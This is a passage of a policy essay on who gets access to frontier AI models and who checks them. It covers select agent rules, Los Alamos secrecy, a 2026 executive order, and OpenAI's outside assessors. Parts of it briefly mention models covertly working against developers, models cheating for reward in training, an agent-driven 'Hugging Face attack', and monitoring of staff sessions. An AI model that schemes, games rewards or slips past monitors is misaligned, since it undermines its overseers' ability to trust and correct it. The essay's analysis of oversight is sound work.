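- Ebola: (14 ÷ 6) ÷ (26 ÷ 17) = 1.5 times

Even these figures may overstate the laws' effect. The team acknowledged that it could not match funding to particular papers. Funding rose after the attacks of 2001, and a grant that pays for a new high-security laboratory may produce no papers for years. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, added that the study did not account for the type of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, the expense of animal experiments under high containment, or universities making scientists charge more of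 their salaries to grants. The comparison with *Klebsiella* should account for the salaries, but not for high-containment work, which *Klebsiella* research rarely needs. Morse's objections are sound, though he wasn't a neutral critic, since he had co-chaired the committee that planned the first select agent rules.

The field as a whole grew. Scientists published more papers a year on both pathogens, newcomers joined, and more institutions took part. Contrary to the team's expectation, no small group of approved laboratories became gatekeepers. More of the newcomers left, though, which Morse thinks may reflect graduate students changing fields after their degrees. In interviews, scientists said their partnerships had survived, but that limits on sending organisms to each other and on entering laboratories had made working together much slower. Nearly all complained about paperwork.

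Earlier surveys found similar complaints. In 2004 and 2005, about 40 per cent of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades that the rules required, and over 20 per cent said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. Yet in a later survey 93.4 per cent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

So the laws probably made the research more expensive, and the government paid for more of it anyway. But an independent AI researcher whose work becomes three times as expensive doesn't usually get three times the budget. Anthropic and OpenAI have given defenders credits, but mostly to organisations, and for fixing software rather than studying the models.

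Some of the burden on biology research came from applying the same controls to every select agent, however dangerous. In 2009 government advisers recommended shortening the list or dividing it by risk, and in 2010 President Obama ordered a separate top tier. A panel chose 13 agents for it from a list that later stood at 65. An AI developer that puts exploit development and malware analysis in different tiers follows the same principle.

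### Secrecy at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how restricting information can affect people who have clearance. The evidence is mostly participants' recollections.

General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, wanted the work compartmentalised so that people learned only what their own task required. *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000) quotes him calling this "the very heart of security". He also thought it made the project more efficient, since scientists who couldn't satisfy their curiosity about other people's work would get on with their own.

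Many of the scientists disagreed. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, complained in 1942 that orders to withhold information from old friends spoiled discussion even of unrestricted subjects. Edward Condon, the associate director of Los Alamos, resigned in April 1943, citing the obsession with compartmentalization and security as one reason.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos, allowed more openness within the laboratory. Every scientifically qualified member of staff could attend a weekly Colloquium, hear about other groups' progress and suggest solutions to problems outside their own field. According to Thorpe and Shapin, this collegial arrangement was in tension with the military hierarchy throughout the project.

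In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that a group of young engineers worked faster once they were told what their work was for. They ran calculations on punched-card machines, and the army hadn't told them what the numbers meant. When Feynman took over the group, it had solved three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain that they were helping to design a bomb. They began to work at night and invent better methods, and solved nine problems in the next three months.

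That is nine times the earlier rate, but Feynman had also taken over from a supervisor who had stopped supervising, and the group had started running two or three problems through the machines at once. Nobody can tell from his account how much of the improvement came from the lecture.

The other occasion concerned safety at Oak Ridge, the plant in Tennessee that separated uranium for the bomb. The army knew roughly how much purified uranium would explode and was confident the plant would never have that much in one place. It didn't know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far more effective at splitting uranium. A much smaller amount dissolved in water can therefore start a reaction that kills everyone nearby. Emilio Segrè, visiting from Los Alamos, saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution, and when he asked, they said they would handle the purified kind the same way.

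Oppenheimer sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to fix this. An officer told Feynman to give the engineers rules to follow without explaining the physics behind them. Feynman replied that nobody could follow such rules safely without understanding them, and a colonel agreed after five minutes. The engineers then redesigned the plant.

Feynman was a storyteller and may have embellished both stories. The second is better evidence because anyone can check the physics behind the danger without relying on his memory. It is an unusually clear case of compartmentalization keeping the people closest to a hazard from knowing about it.

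But both stories are about people who already worked on the project, so they support telling insiders more and provide little evidence about whether to admit outsiders. Openness also carried a risk. Klaus Fuchs, a spy who carried secrets to Santa Fe, could presumably attend the Colloquium like everyone else.

### AI research that people gave up

Outside researchers were already complaining about access to AI models when the best ones were open to any paying customer. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published papers and interviewed AI researchers. Access considerably influenced what the researchers chose to study. They had dropped some projects, including some about behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. In other cases they could run an experiment but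 not explain the result, because the developer had not disclosed how it built or trained the model.

Interviews like these show that restrictions change what people study. They don't show how much valuable research the restrictions prevented, since some of the abandoned projects might have failed anyway. Researchers in 2023 could at least send prompts to GPT-4, but researchers whom a developer has not approved for a gated model can't even send it prompts.

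People who had access to a model could lose it if they tested the model too aggressively. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) wrote that the leading developers' terms of service prohibited much safety research, so someone who tried to trick a model into harmful behaviour risked a ban or legal action. They asked Congress to protect researchers who test AI in good faith and follow strict rules, as many software companies already did for people who look for security flaws. They also wanted the government to pay rewards for reports of unsafe behaviour. The proposal drew on an academic paper by Longpre and others, and more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter supporting the idea in March 2024.

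Klyman and colleagues thought the threat mattered most to researchers without connections. Much of the published work came from laboratories with direct links to the companies they assessed, while thousands of other researchers might not want to take the risk.

They also claimed that testing adds no danger, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. That seems too strong for hazardous capabilities. A tester who gets a model to explain how to make a virus more dangerous now has that explanation, which an adversary might never have given them. A safe harbour can still be worthwhile, because it protects testers from punishment without requiring the developer to give them a model with its safeguards off.

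*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a review for the Mozilla Foundation, examined the terms that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection offered in 2024. It found that some of these developers subsidised access for researchers, but few had a sufficient appeals process for people whose accounts they suspended. Most were unclear about which version of a model a user was getting, or did not keep versions stable, so other researchers had trouble reproducing results. Because the developers decided who got access, they could favour research that suited their own priorities or threatened their business less.

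### What had changed by 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have since created a formal route, but only for researchers who look for flaws in software, so it doesn't help virologists. It is also narrower than the safe harbour proposed in 2024, which would have covered anyone testing an AI model in good faith.

Progress on appeals has been uneven. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended a fast track for researchers. Two years later Anthropic was letting rejected applicants try again, but OpenAI was not.

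Some users still get refusals after approval. Daybreak Blue hardly helps an individual who develops exploits, and she can't apply for Daybreak Red, so waiting won't get her the access she needs.

Those who can apply still lose time. Even if Anthropic meets its targets, a testing firm waits about 21 days for Red Team Access and permission to work on a client's systems, which is 14 per cent of the 150-day head start estimated earlier. The target for the Defense tier is two days, or a little over 1 per cent. A delay that would hardly matter in the history of science can use up a good part of the period when a defensive tool is most valuable.

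### Who bears the cost

Much of the work of getting access is the same for one user as for many. If an applicant needs 40 hours to fill in forms, secure its computers and collect evidence, a firm with 75 approved users spends about half an hour per user, while a self-employed researcher spends a full working week. The 40 hours are invented, but any fixed amount of work has this effect.

Large technology firms are best placed to cope with restricted access. A large firm has lawyers and security staff, and probably an account manager at the developer who can find out why the model refused a request. If one application for access fails, the firm's other teams can keep working with the tools they have.

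A university group has more trouble. It may have to attest to background checks and managed devices for students who bring their own laptops and leave after a few years. The price can also exclude it. At the rates Anthropic set for Project Glasswing once the credits ran out, an experiment with 1,000 runs, each sending the model 200,000 tokens and getting 20,000 back, would cost:

1,000 × (0.2 × $25 + 0.02 × $125) = $7,500

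A reviewer might then ask the group to repeat the experiment on the latest version, which would cost another $7,500. That would be a negligible expense for a bank's security department, but it could be a large part of a doctoral student's research budget.

Open-source maintainers already receive more reports from people with strong models than they can handle. A maintainer with the same model could check the reports and draft patches faster, so denying her access makes the backlog longer. But access wouldn't give her more hours in the week, and she might benefit more from a salary.

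A researcher outside the United States can lose access overnight because of her nationality, as the June order showed, and no amount of preparation removes that risk. The longer-term evidence from the select agent study is mixed. After 2002, American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola but fewer on anthrax. The anthrax decline was in research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria, which is surprising because the laws mainly restricted possession. Perhaps people became wary of anything connected with anthrax, though the study can't confirm this.

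Restricting access also harms people who never apply for it. If a university group gives up a project that would have exposed a weakness in a hospital's scanner, the hospital stays vulnerable and doesn't know why. This harm is easy to underestimate because developers see the misuse they failed to stop but not the discoveries their restrictions prevented.

### Research that should be slower

Supporters of restriction can answer that some research ought to be slow and expensive. Papers per million dollars is a poor measure of biology's value to society, because a paper on making a virus spread more easily counts as much as one on a vaccine. If the laws mostly discouraged the first kind, some of the lost efficiency was a benefit. The study counted papers without judging their value, so it can't show whether this was the case.

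The case for restricting access is strongest where a bad actor has no other source. Morse cites two scientists, Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, who accept that controls add a good deal of security for smallpox, which no longer circulates in nature, but point out that someone with microbiological training can isolate many other select agents from the environment. Controls on those agents place the same burden on legitimate laboratories but give the public less protection. Casadevall and Relman also warn that the rules might hinder work on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable to attacks and epidemics. Similarly, restricting an AI model protects the public more when the model has no close rival than when an open-weight model can match it.

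### What monitored access can replace

Supporters also argue that researchers can do most useful work through monitored access to a model on the developer's servers. Bucknall and Trager found that many tests of what a model can do need only prompts and answers, preferably after some retraining for the task. They recommended research accounts that would let trusted people retrain models, see the probability the model assigns to each word, and keep using old versions after the developer released new ones. Retraining a hazardous model would need close supervision because it can undo the model's refusals.

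This is a good answer for most security work, in which people give code to a model and check what it finds. The table shows how well it works for people who study the models themselves.

| Question | Access needed | Does monitored use serve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do something dangerous? | Prompts and answers, often with some safeguards off | Mostly, if the developer offers such a version |
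| Does an earlier result still hold? | The same version of the model | Only while the developer keeps it running |
| What in its training caused this behaviour? | Training data, copies saved during training, related models | Only if the developer supplies them |
| What is happening inside the model? | Its internal calculations, and the ability to change them | Rarely |

Monitored access also works badly for people who can't let the developer see their work. A defence contractor may not be allowed to send its code to someone else's servers. A researcher who suspects that a company's safety claims are wrong may not want that company to read her experiments before she publishes.

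Interpretability research is the hardest to support under restricted access because it needs so much data. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer passes on 16,000 two-byte numbers for every token. Recording them all takes 3.2 megabytes per token. If an outside researcher had the one-gigabyte monthly limit that RAND suggested for a company's own staff, she could take away the record of only about 310 tokens each month, or some 230 words. She would have to run her analysis on the developer's computers and take out only the results. A developer could build a system for that, but it would have to check that her code wasn't being used to smuggle out the model's weights.

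Researchers can answer many questions by studying open-weight models instead. But some of the projects they had dropped by 2023 were about behaviour found only in the most capable models, and they can't study that behaviour in open-weight models that don't have it yet.

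## Who chooses the insiders and who checks them

Researchers need approval to study the newest models, and during 2026 the US government took over part of that decision from the developers. In April Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing itself. In late June OpenAI released a model only to customers whose names it had given to the government. At the end of the year, checking what approved people did with their access was still mostly up to the companies.

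### What the June order allows

President Trump's June order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, doesn't make anyone get a licence. The White House text rules out using its section on frontier models to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It asks agencies to design a voluntary process instead:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
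2. The developer gives federal agencies access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out several gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could cover too few models, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Federal systems would also hold sensitive details about many companies' models, which would make those systems a target.

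Having the government choose the insiders doesn't have to reduce their number. The order directs the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Anthropic's first partners included few such organisations.

But the government is also a user. Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff. The order calls for protections against insider risk when agencies hold a model, but it doesn't assign any outside body to check what the agencies do with it.

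### Twenty customers

The framework wasn't ready when OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, so the White House asked the company to limit the model to a small number of government-approved partners, according to Hadas Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

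Roughly 20 customers got access to Sol. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI had named none of them and did not think the model crossed the company's risk threshold. So the government restricted a model that its developer considered safe enough to release more widely.

OpenAI's launch announcement was milder than the memo. It described a group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which means only that OpenAI told officials who the partners were, not that it needed permission. The memo is probably the better evidence, since Altman wrote it for his own staff. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which also sounds like permission.

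Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government had gained the powers of a licensing agency without any law that grants them. It was deciding what standards a model must meet, who could use it early and when the public could. According to the paper, companies went along because they had seen the June directive force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The centre is a liberal think tank critical of the administration, and its claim about the companies' motive is an inference. CNN's source gave a different reason, which could also be true, that OpenAI saw the limit as a path to a public launch while no real federal rules existed.

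### Who controlled the partner lists

In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the government's role was growing. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was dictating which companies could use the latest models, and one of them said future releases would require explicit government approval of each partner. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

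The denial is hard to reconcile with the events of June, when the Commerce Department itself listed the organisations that could use Mythos 5. The evidence for July and afterwards is weaker because CNBC relied on unnamed sources. Anthropic's published rules from early December describe government review only for Specialized Access, its top tier. If those rules are complete, Anthropic still decides whether a hospital or a penetration-testing firm gets access to a lower tier. "Dictating" seems a fair description of what happened in June, but too strong for most of the applications companies were handling by December.

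One of CNBC's sources said that the White House would use Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that it launched on 14 July, to decide who gets new models. But according to National Law Review, Gold Eagle carries out section 2(d) of the June order, which concerns finding and fixing flaws, and leaves the separate process for frontier models in section 3 unchanged. The source may have confused the two processes, or the White House may have planned to use Gold Eagle for purposes the order doesn't cover.

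Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws that AI systems have found, removes duplicates and decides which flaws are most urgent. It then passes selected reports to VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University where the people who find flaws already work with the companies that can fix them. This could reduce the backlog of unchecked findings from projects like Glasswing, though open-source maintainers would still have to write the patches.

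A company that reports flaws to Gold Eagle therefore has no reason to expect a model in return. At the launch, it could not find out how to take part, what would happen to confidential information it submitted, or how officials would decide which flaws took priority. The main legal protections for companies that share such information were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed them.

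### A framework that few people could read

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government finished the framework for frontier models by its August deadline. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted in September that the framework was still secret, although the classified tests are only one part of it.

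Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that the big companies had read the framework while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the administration to publish the framework. In the same month, The Information described membership of the "trusted partner" programme as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America, but firms could not find out how the government grants that status.

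Congress was having trouble too. On 6 October Democrats were pressing the White House about the framework, according to Ashley Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. A week later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the article for the Center for American Progress, so the two shouldn't count as independent assessments.)

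On 3 December administration officials met six large AI companies and agreed with them on deadlines for audits and internal controls. None of the deadlines concerns how the government chooses trusted partners.

Conner gives the example that the administration could decide that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee is not, and let one party use a much better model before an election. He doesn't claim this has happened, but under a secret process nobody outside could tell whether it had.

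If developers made the choice, they might still favour their investors and best customers. The government is less likely to care about a developer's sales, but it has interests of its own. While officials were deciding who could use Anthropic's models, the Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk and Anthropic was suing over the designation.

### Criteria, reasons and appeals

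Suppose a firm with 40 employees writes control software for water companies. It applies to become a trusted partner and gets a one-line refusal. The firm may be too small, its network may not be secure enough, or an official may have confused it with another company.

Published criteria would help before the firm applied. If the rules required 500 employees, the firm would know not to apply, and a senator from a state full of small water suppliers could ask why size matters. Outsiders could also compare decisions, and would notice if a similar firm with better political connections got in. If the firm received a written reason for its rejection, it could learn that it needed to fix its network before trying again. If the official had made a mistake, the firm would need an appeal, ideally to someone else.

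Handling appeals would take little work at the present scale. If reviewers wrongly rejected 5 per cent of 200 suitable organisations, only ten would have grounds to complain. Deciding appeals quickly is harder. An appeal that takes 60 days uses up 40 per cent of a 150-day head start. Granting a lower tier of access in the meantime, as Anthropic does, would reduce the effect of a slow decision.

The best objection to publishing the criteria is that they would help a hostile applicant prepare, or reveal what the government knows about a model. This is a good reason to keep some details secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could classify the tests but publish a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether the government will review their model. The government could likewise publish its requirements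 for partners' security and ownership without publishing the intelligence that led it to reject a particular company.

The June order provides none of this. It also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a rejected company would have to sue under some other law.

### What compulsory limits would need

The US government would probably need a new statute to make its choice of users binding. Under the major questions doctrine, American courts require an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. The power to decide who may use the most capable AI models would probably count.

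The law would also have to survive a free speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts would probably treat both the algorithms behind a model and what a person writes with its help as protected speech. They would be less likely to protect the weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads. A rule that requires official permission before speaking is a "prior restraint", and judges are usually very suspicious of those.

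American courts allow some permit systems if they have safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system because it lacked them. The Court said that a censor must, within a short fixed time, either permit the film or go to court to stop it, and that the court must then rule promptly. In other cases, the Court has required narrow and definite standards for permits, so that officials can't refuse them to people they dislike.

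Nobody knows whether judges would apply these cases to a list of approved users for an AI model. If they did, the government would have to offer much of what the firm with 40 employees lacked. A compulsory system with clear standards, deadlines and judges could easily treat applicants better than a voluntary one without them.

Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to do so. The administration would have to disclose each use of the power, companies could challenge the restriction in court, and Congress might be able to override it.

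### What an inspector needs

Fair admission would still leave the approved people to be watched, and a watcher can only report what she is able to see. In January 2026 researchers proposed a taxonomy of evaluators' access that has three parts:

- **Model access:** whether the evaluator can only send prompts, or can also retrain the model or examine its internal calculations.
- **Information:** what the developer tells her about how it trained the model, what its own tests found and how the safeguards work.
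- **Time:** how long she has, and how early in the model's development she can start.

A shortage of any one of these can spoil an evaluation. Two days may be too short to run a useful experiment, even with access to the model's weights. An evaluator who has two months but only the public version may conclude that the model can't do something when it has only learned to refuse.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was short of time, and its brief left out the agents' first unexpected messages.

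These three parts suit someone testing a model. To check the human insiders, a person also needs records of what the insiders asked the model to do and a way to talk to staff without their managers listening.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, and thezvi quotes the agreements' terms at length.

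| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records, some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, samples of its behaviour and monitoring records from that run |
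| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough and cover enough | Selected public and unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it studies with its own software |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. It is a sensible place to look for misbehaviour because the model can learn to cheat for the reward.

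The agreements give the assessors much better access to models than outside researchers normally get. Apollo can study unreleased models and earlier versions saved during training, which would let it see when an unwanted behavior first appeared. METR sets its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected.

The assessors' time is more limited. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce has six weeks, with a further eight or so planned for early 2027. If a serious incident is equally likely in any week, and the assessors see only what happens while they are there, Transluce's first six weeks, about 12 per cent of a year, would miss about seven in eight of that year's incidents. Old records could reveal some of the missed incidents, but only if OpenAI kept them and hands them over.

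The scope is also narrower than METR wanted. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and asked to analyse incidents inside the company, giving Hugging Face as its example. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". The two organisations have agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not settled its scope as of November.

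Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to inspection. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but a company that OpenAI recently tried to buy is still an awkward choice of inspector.

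#### Redactions and interviews

Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is a reasonable compromise because readers will know when evidence is missing, even though they won't always see it.

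Transluce has a stricter limit. It can't tell the public its results on models that OpenAI only uses internally. Outside checks matter most for these models because nobody else can test them.

The rules on talking to staff are the weakest part. Apollo can publish what it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

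A security engineer might notice that an executive has been running an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, on work that nobody approved. If she isn't on the list and goes to Apollo, her employer will find out before she has explained the problem. If she talks anyway, Apollo can't publish her account without OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence. Her account also has little to do with the four claims Apollo is there to assess, which are about whether models subvert their developers.

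OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. All three consider the November agreements a retreat from Altman's promise and think they make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three aren't neutral witnesses, since they have just lost their jobs, but the published terms support much of what they say.

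Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, raised similar objections. Only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, she said, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and had no Slack account would find the job very difficult.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally. These points make the rules less severe than they first appear, but they don't help the engineer, who needs to speak without OpenAI knowing.

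Assessors are insiders too and could leak, but adding a few of them hardly changes the risk. At the invented leak rate of 0.05 per cent per person per year, Apollo's team of six would add a 0.3 per cent chance of a leak over a full year. Protecting employees' privacy and other companies' secrets is a better reason to keep assessors out of Slack, but OpenAI could address most of those concerns by letting them search only particular channels.

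#### Nobody is checking the people

The four assessments in OpenAI's pilot cover models and how they are tested. As OpenAI describes them, none will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, or how its staff and executives use capabilities that nobody else has. The pilot also doesn't provide the independent review of logs that a small cleared group needs.

It could, without much new machinery. Suppose an assessor reads a random 1 per cent of the sessions in which staff used a model with reduced safeguards. If someone misuses the model in m sessions, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is:

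chance of seeing misuse = 1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵐ

The chance is about 39 per cent for 50 such sessions and about 95 per cent for 300. The assessor would also have to recognise misuse when she saw it, and the sample has to be random. The chance could be zero if the company chooses which sessions she reads or leaves out those of its executives.

Anthropic's pledge deserves the same scrutiny. An evaluator with an employee's access should be able to talk privately with any colleague and see how senior staff use unreleased models such as Model 2.

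### Auditors under the White House Accord

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented its agreements partly as a way to keep its promise under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies had signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team verifies that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses both, and an independent board committee reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

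The board committee is a useful addition because it can give orders to the chief executive, which an embedded assessor can't. But the company hires the auditor, and the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", has no formal means of enforcement.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at the December meeting the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. If they keep to this schedule, they will hire the auditors at least a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors are supposed to check.

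Like OpenAI's pilot, the accord doesn't address who inside a company may use a restricted model, or for what. Its controls are meant to stop models from hacking into systems or helping with biological and chemical threats, and they could catch an employee who uses a model for one of those purposes.

A federal task force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, 120 days after the president announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

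### Inspection that a company can't refuse

Courts and regulators can demand documents that no voluntary assessor would get. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim. A lawsuit lets the state ask for internal messages, including Slack messages, but it usually starts after the harm has happened.

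Some laws apply before a model is released. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company, and how they manage catastrophic risks from using a model internally. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks. The public can't demand to see the summaries, because the law exempts them from California's public records rules.

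SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. A developer has to disclose how far it used third-party evaluators, but it can comply by reporting that it used none. The law may do more for the security engineer, because it protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report one internally. Whether she qualifies would depend on her duties and on how dangerous the executive's project was.

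The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on outside checks. Developers that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, agree to let qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. They also agree to run background checks on staff who could access the model weights. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers to manage the same risks in some way even if they don't sign. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a model used only inside the company may largely fall outside it.
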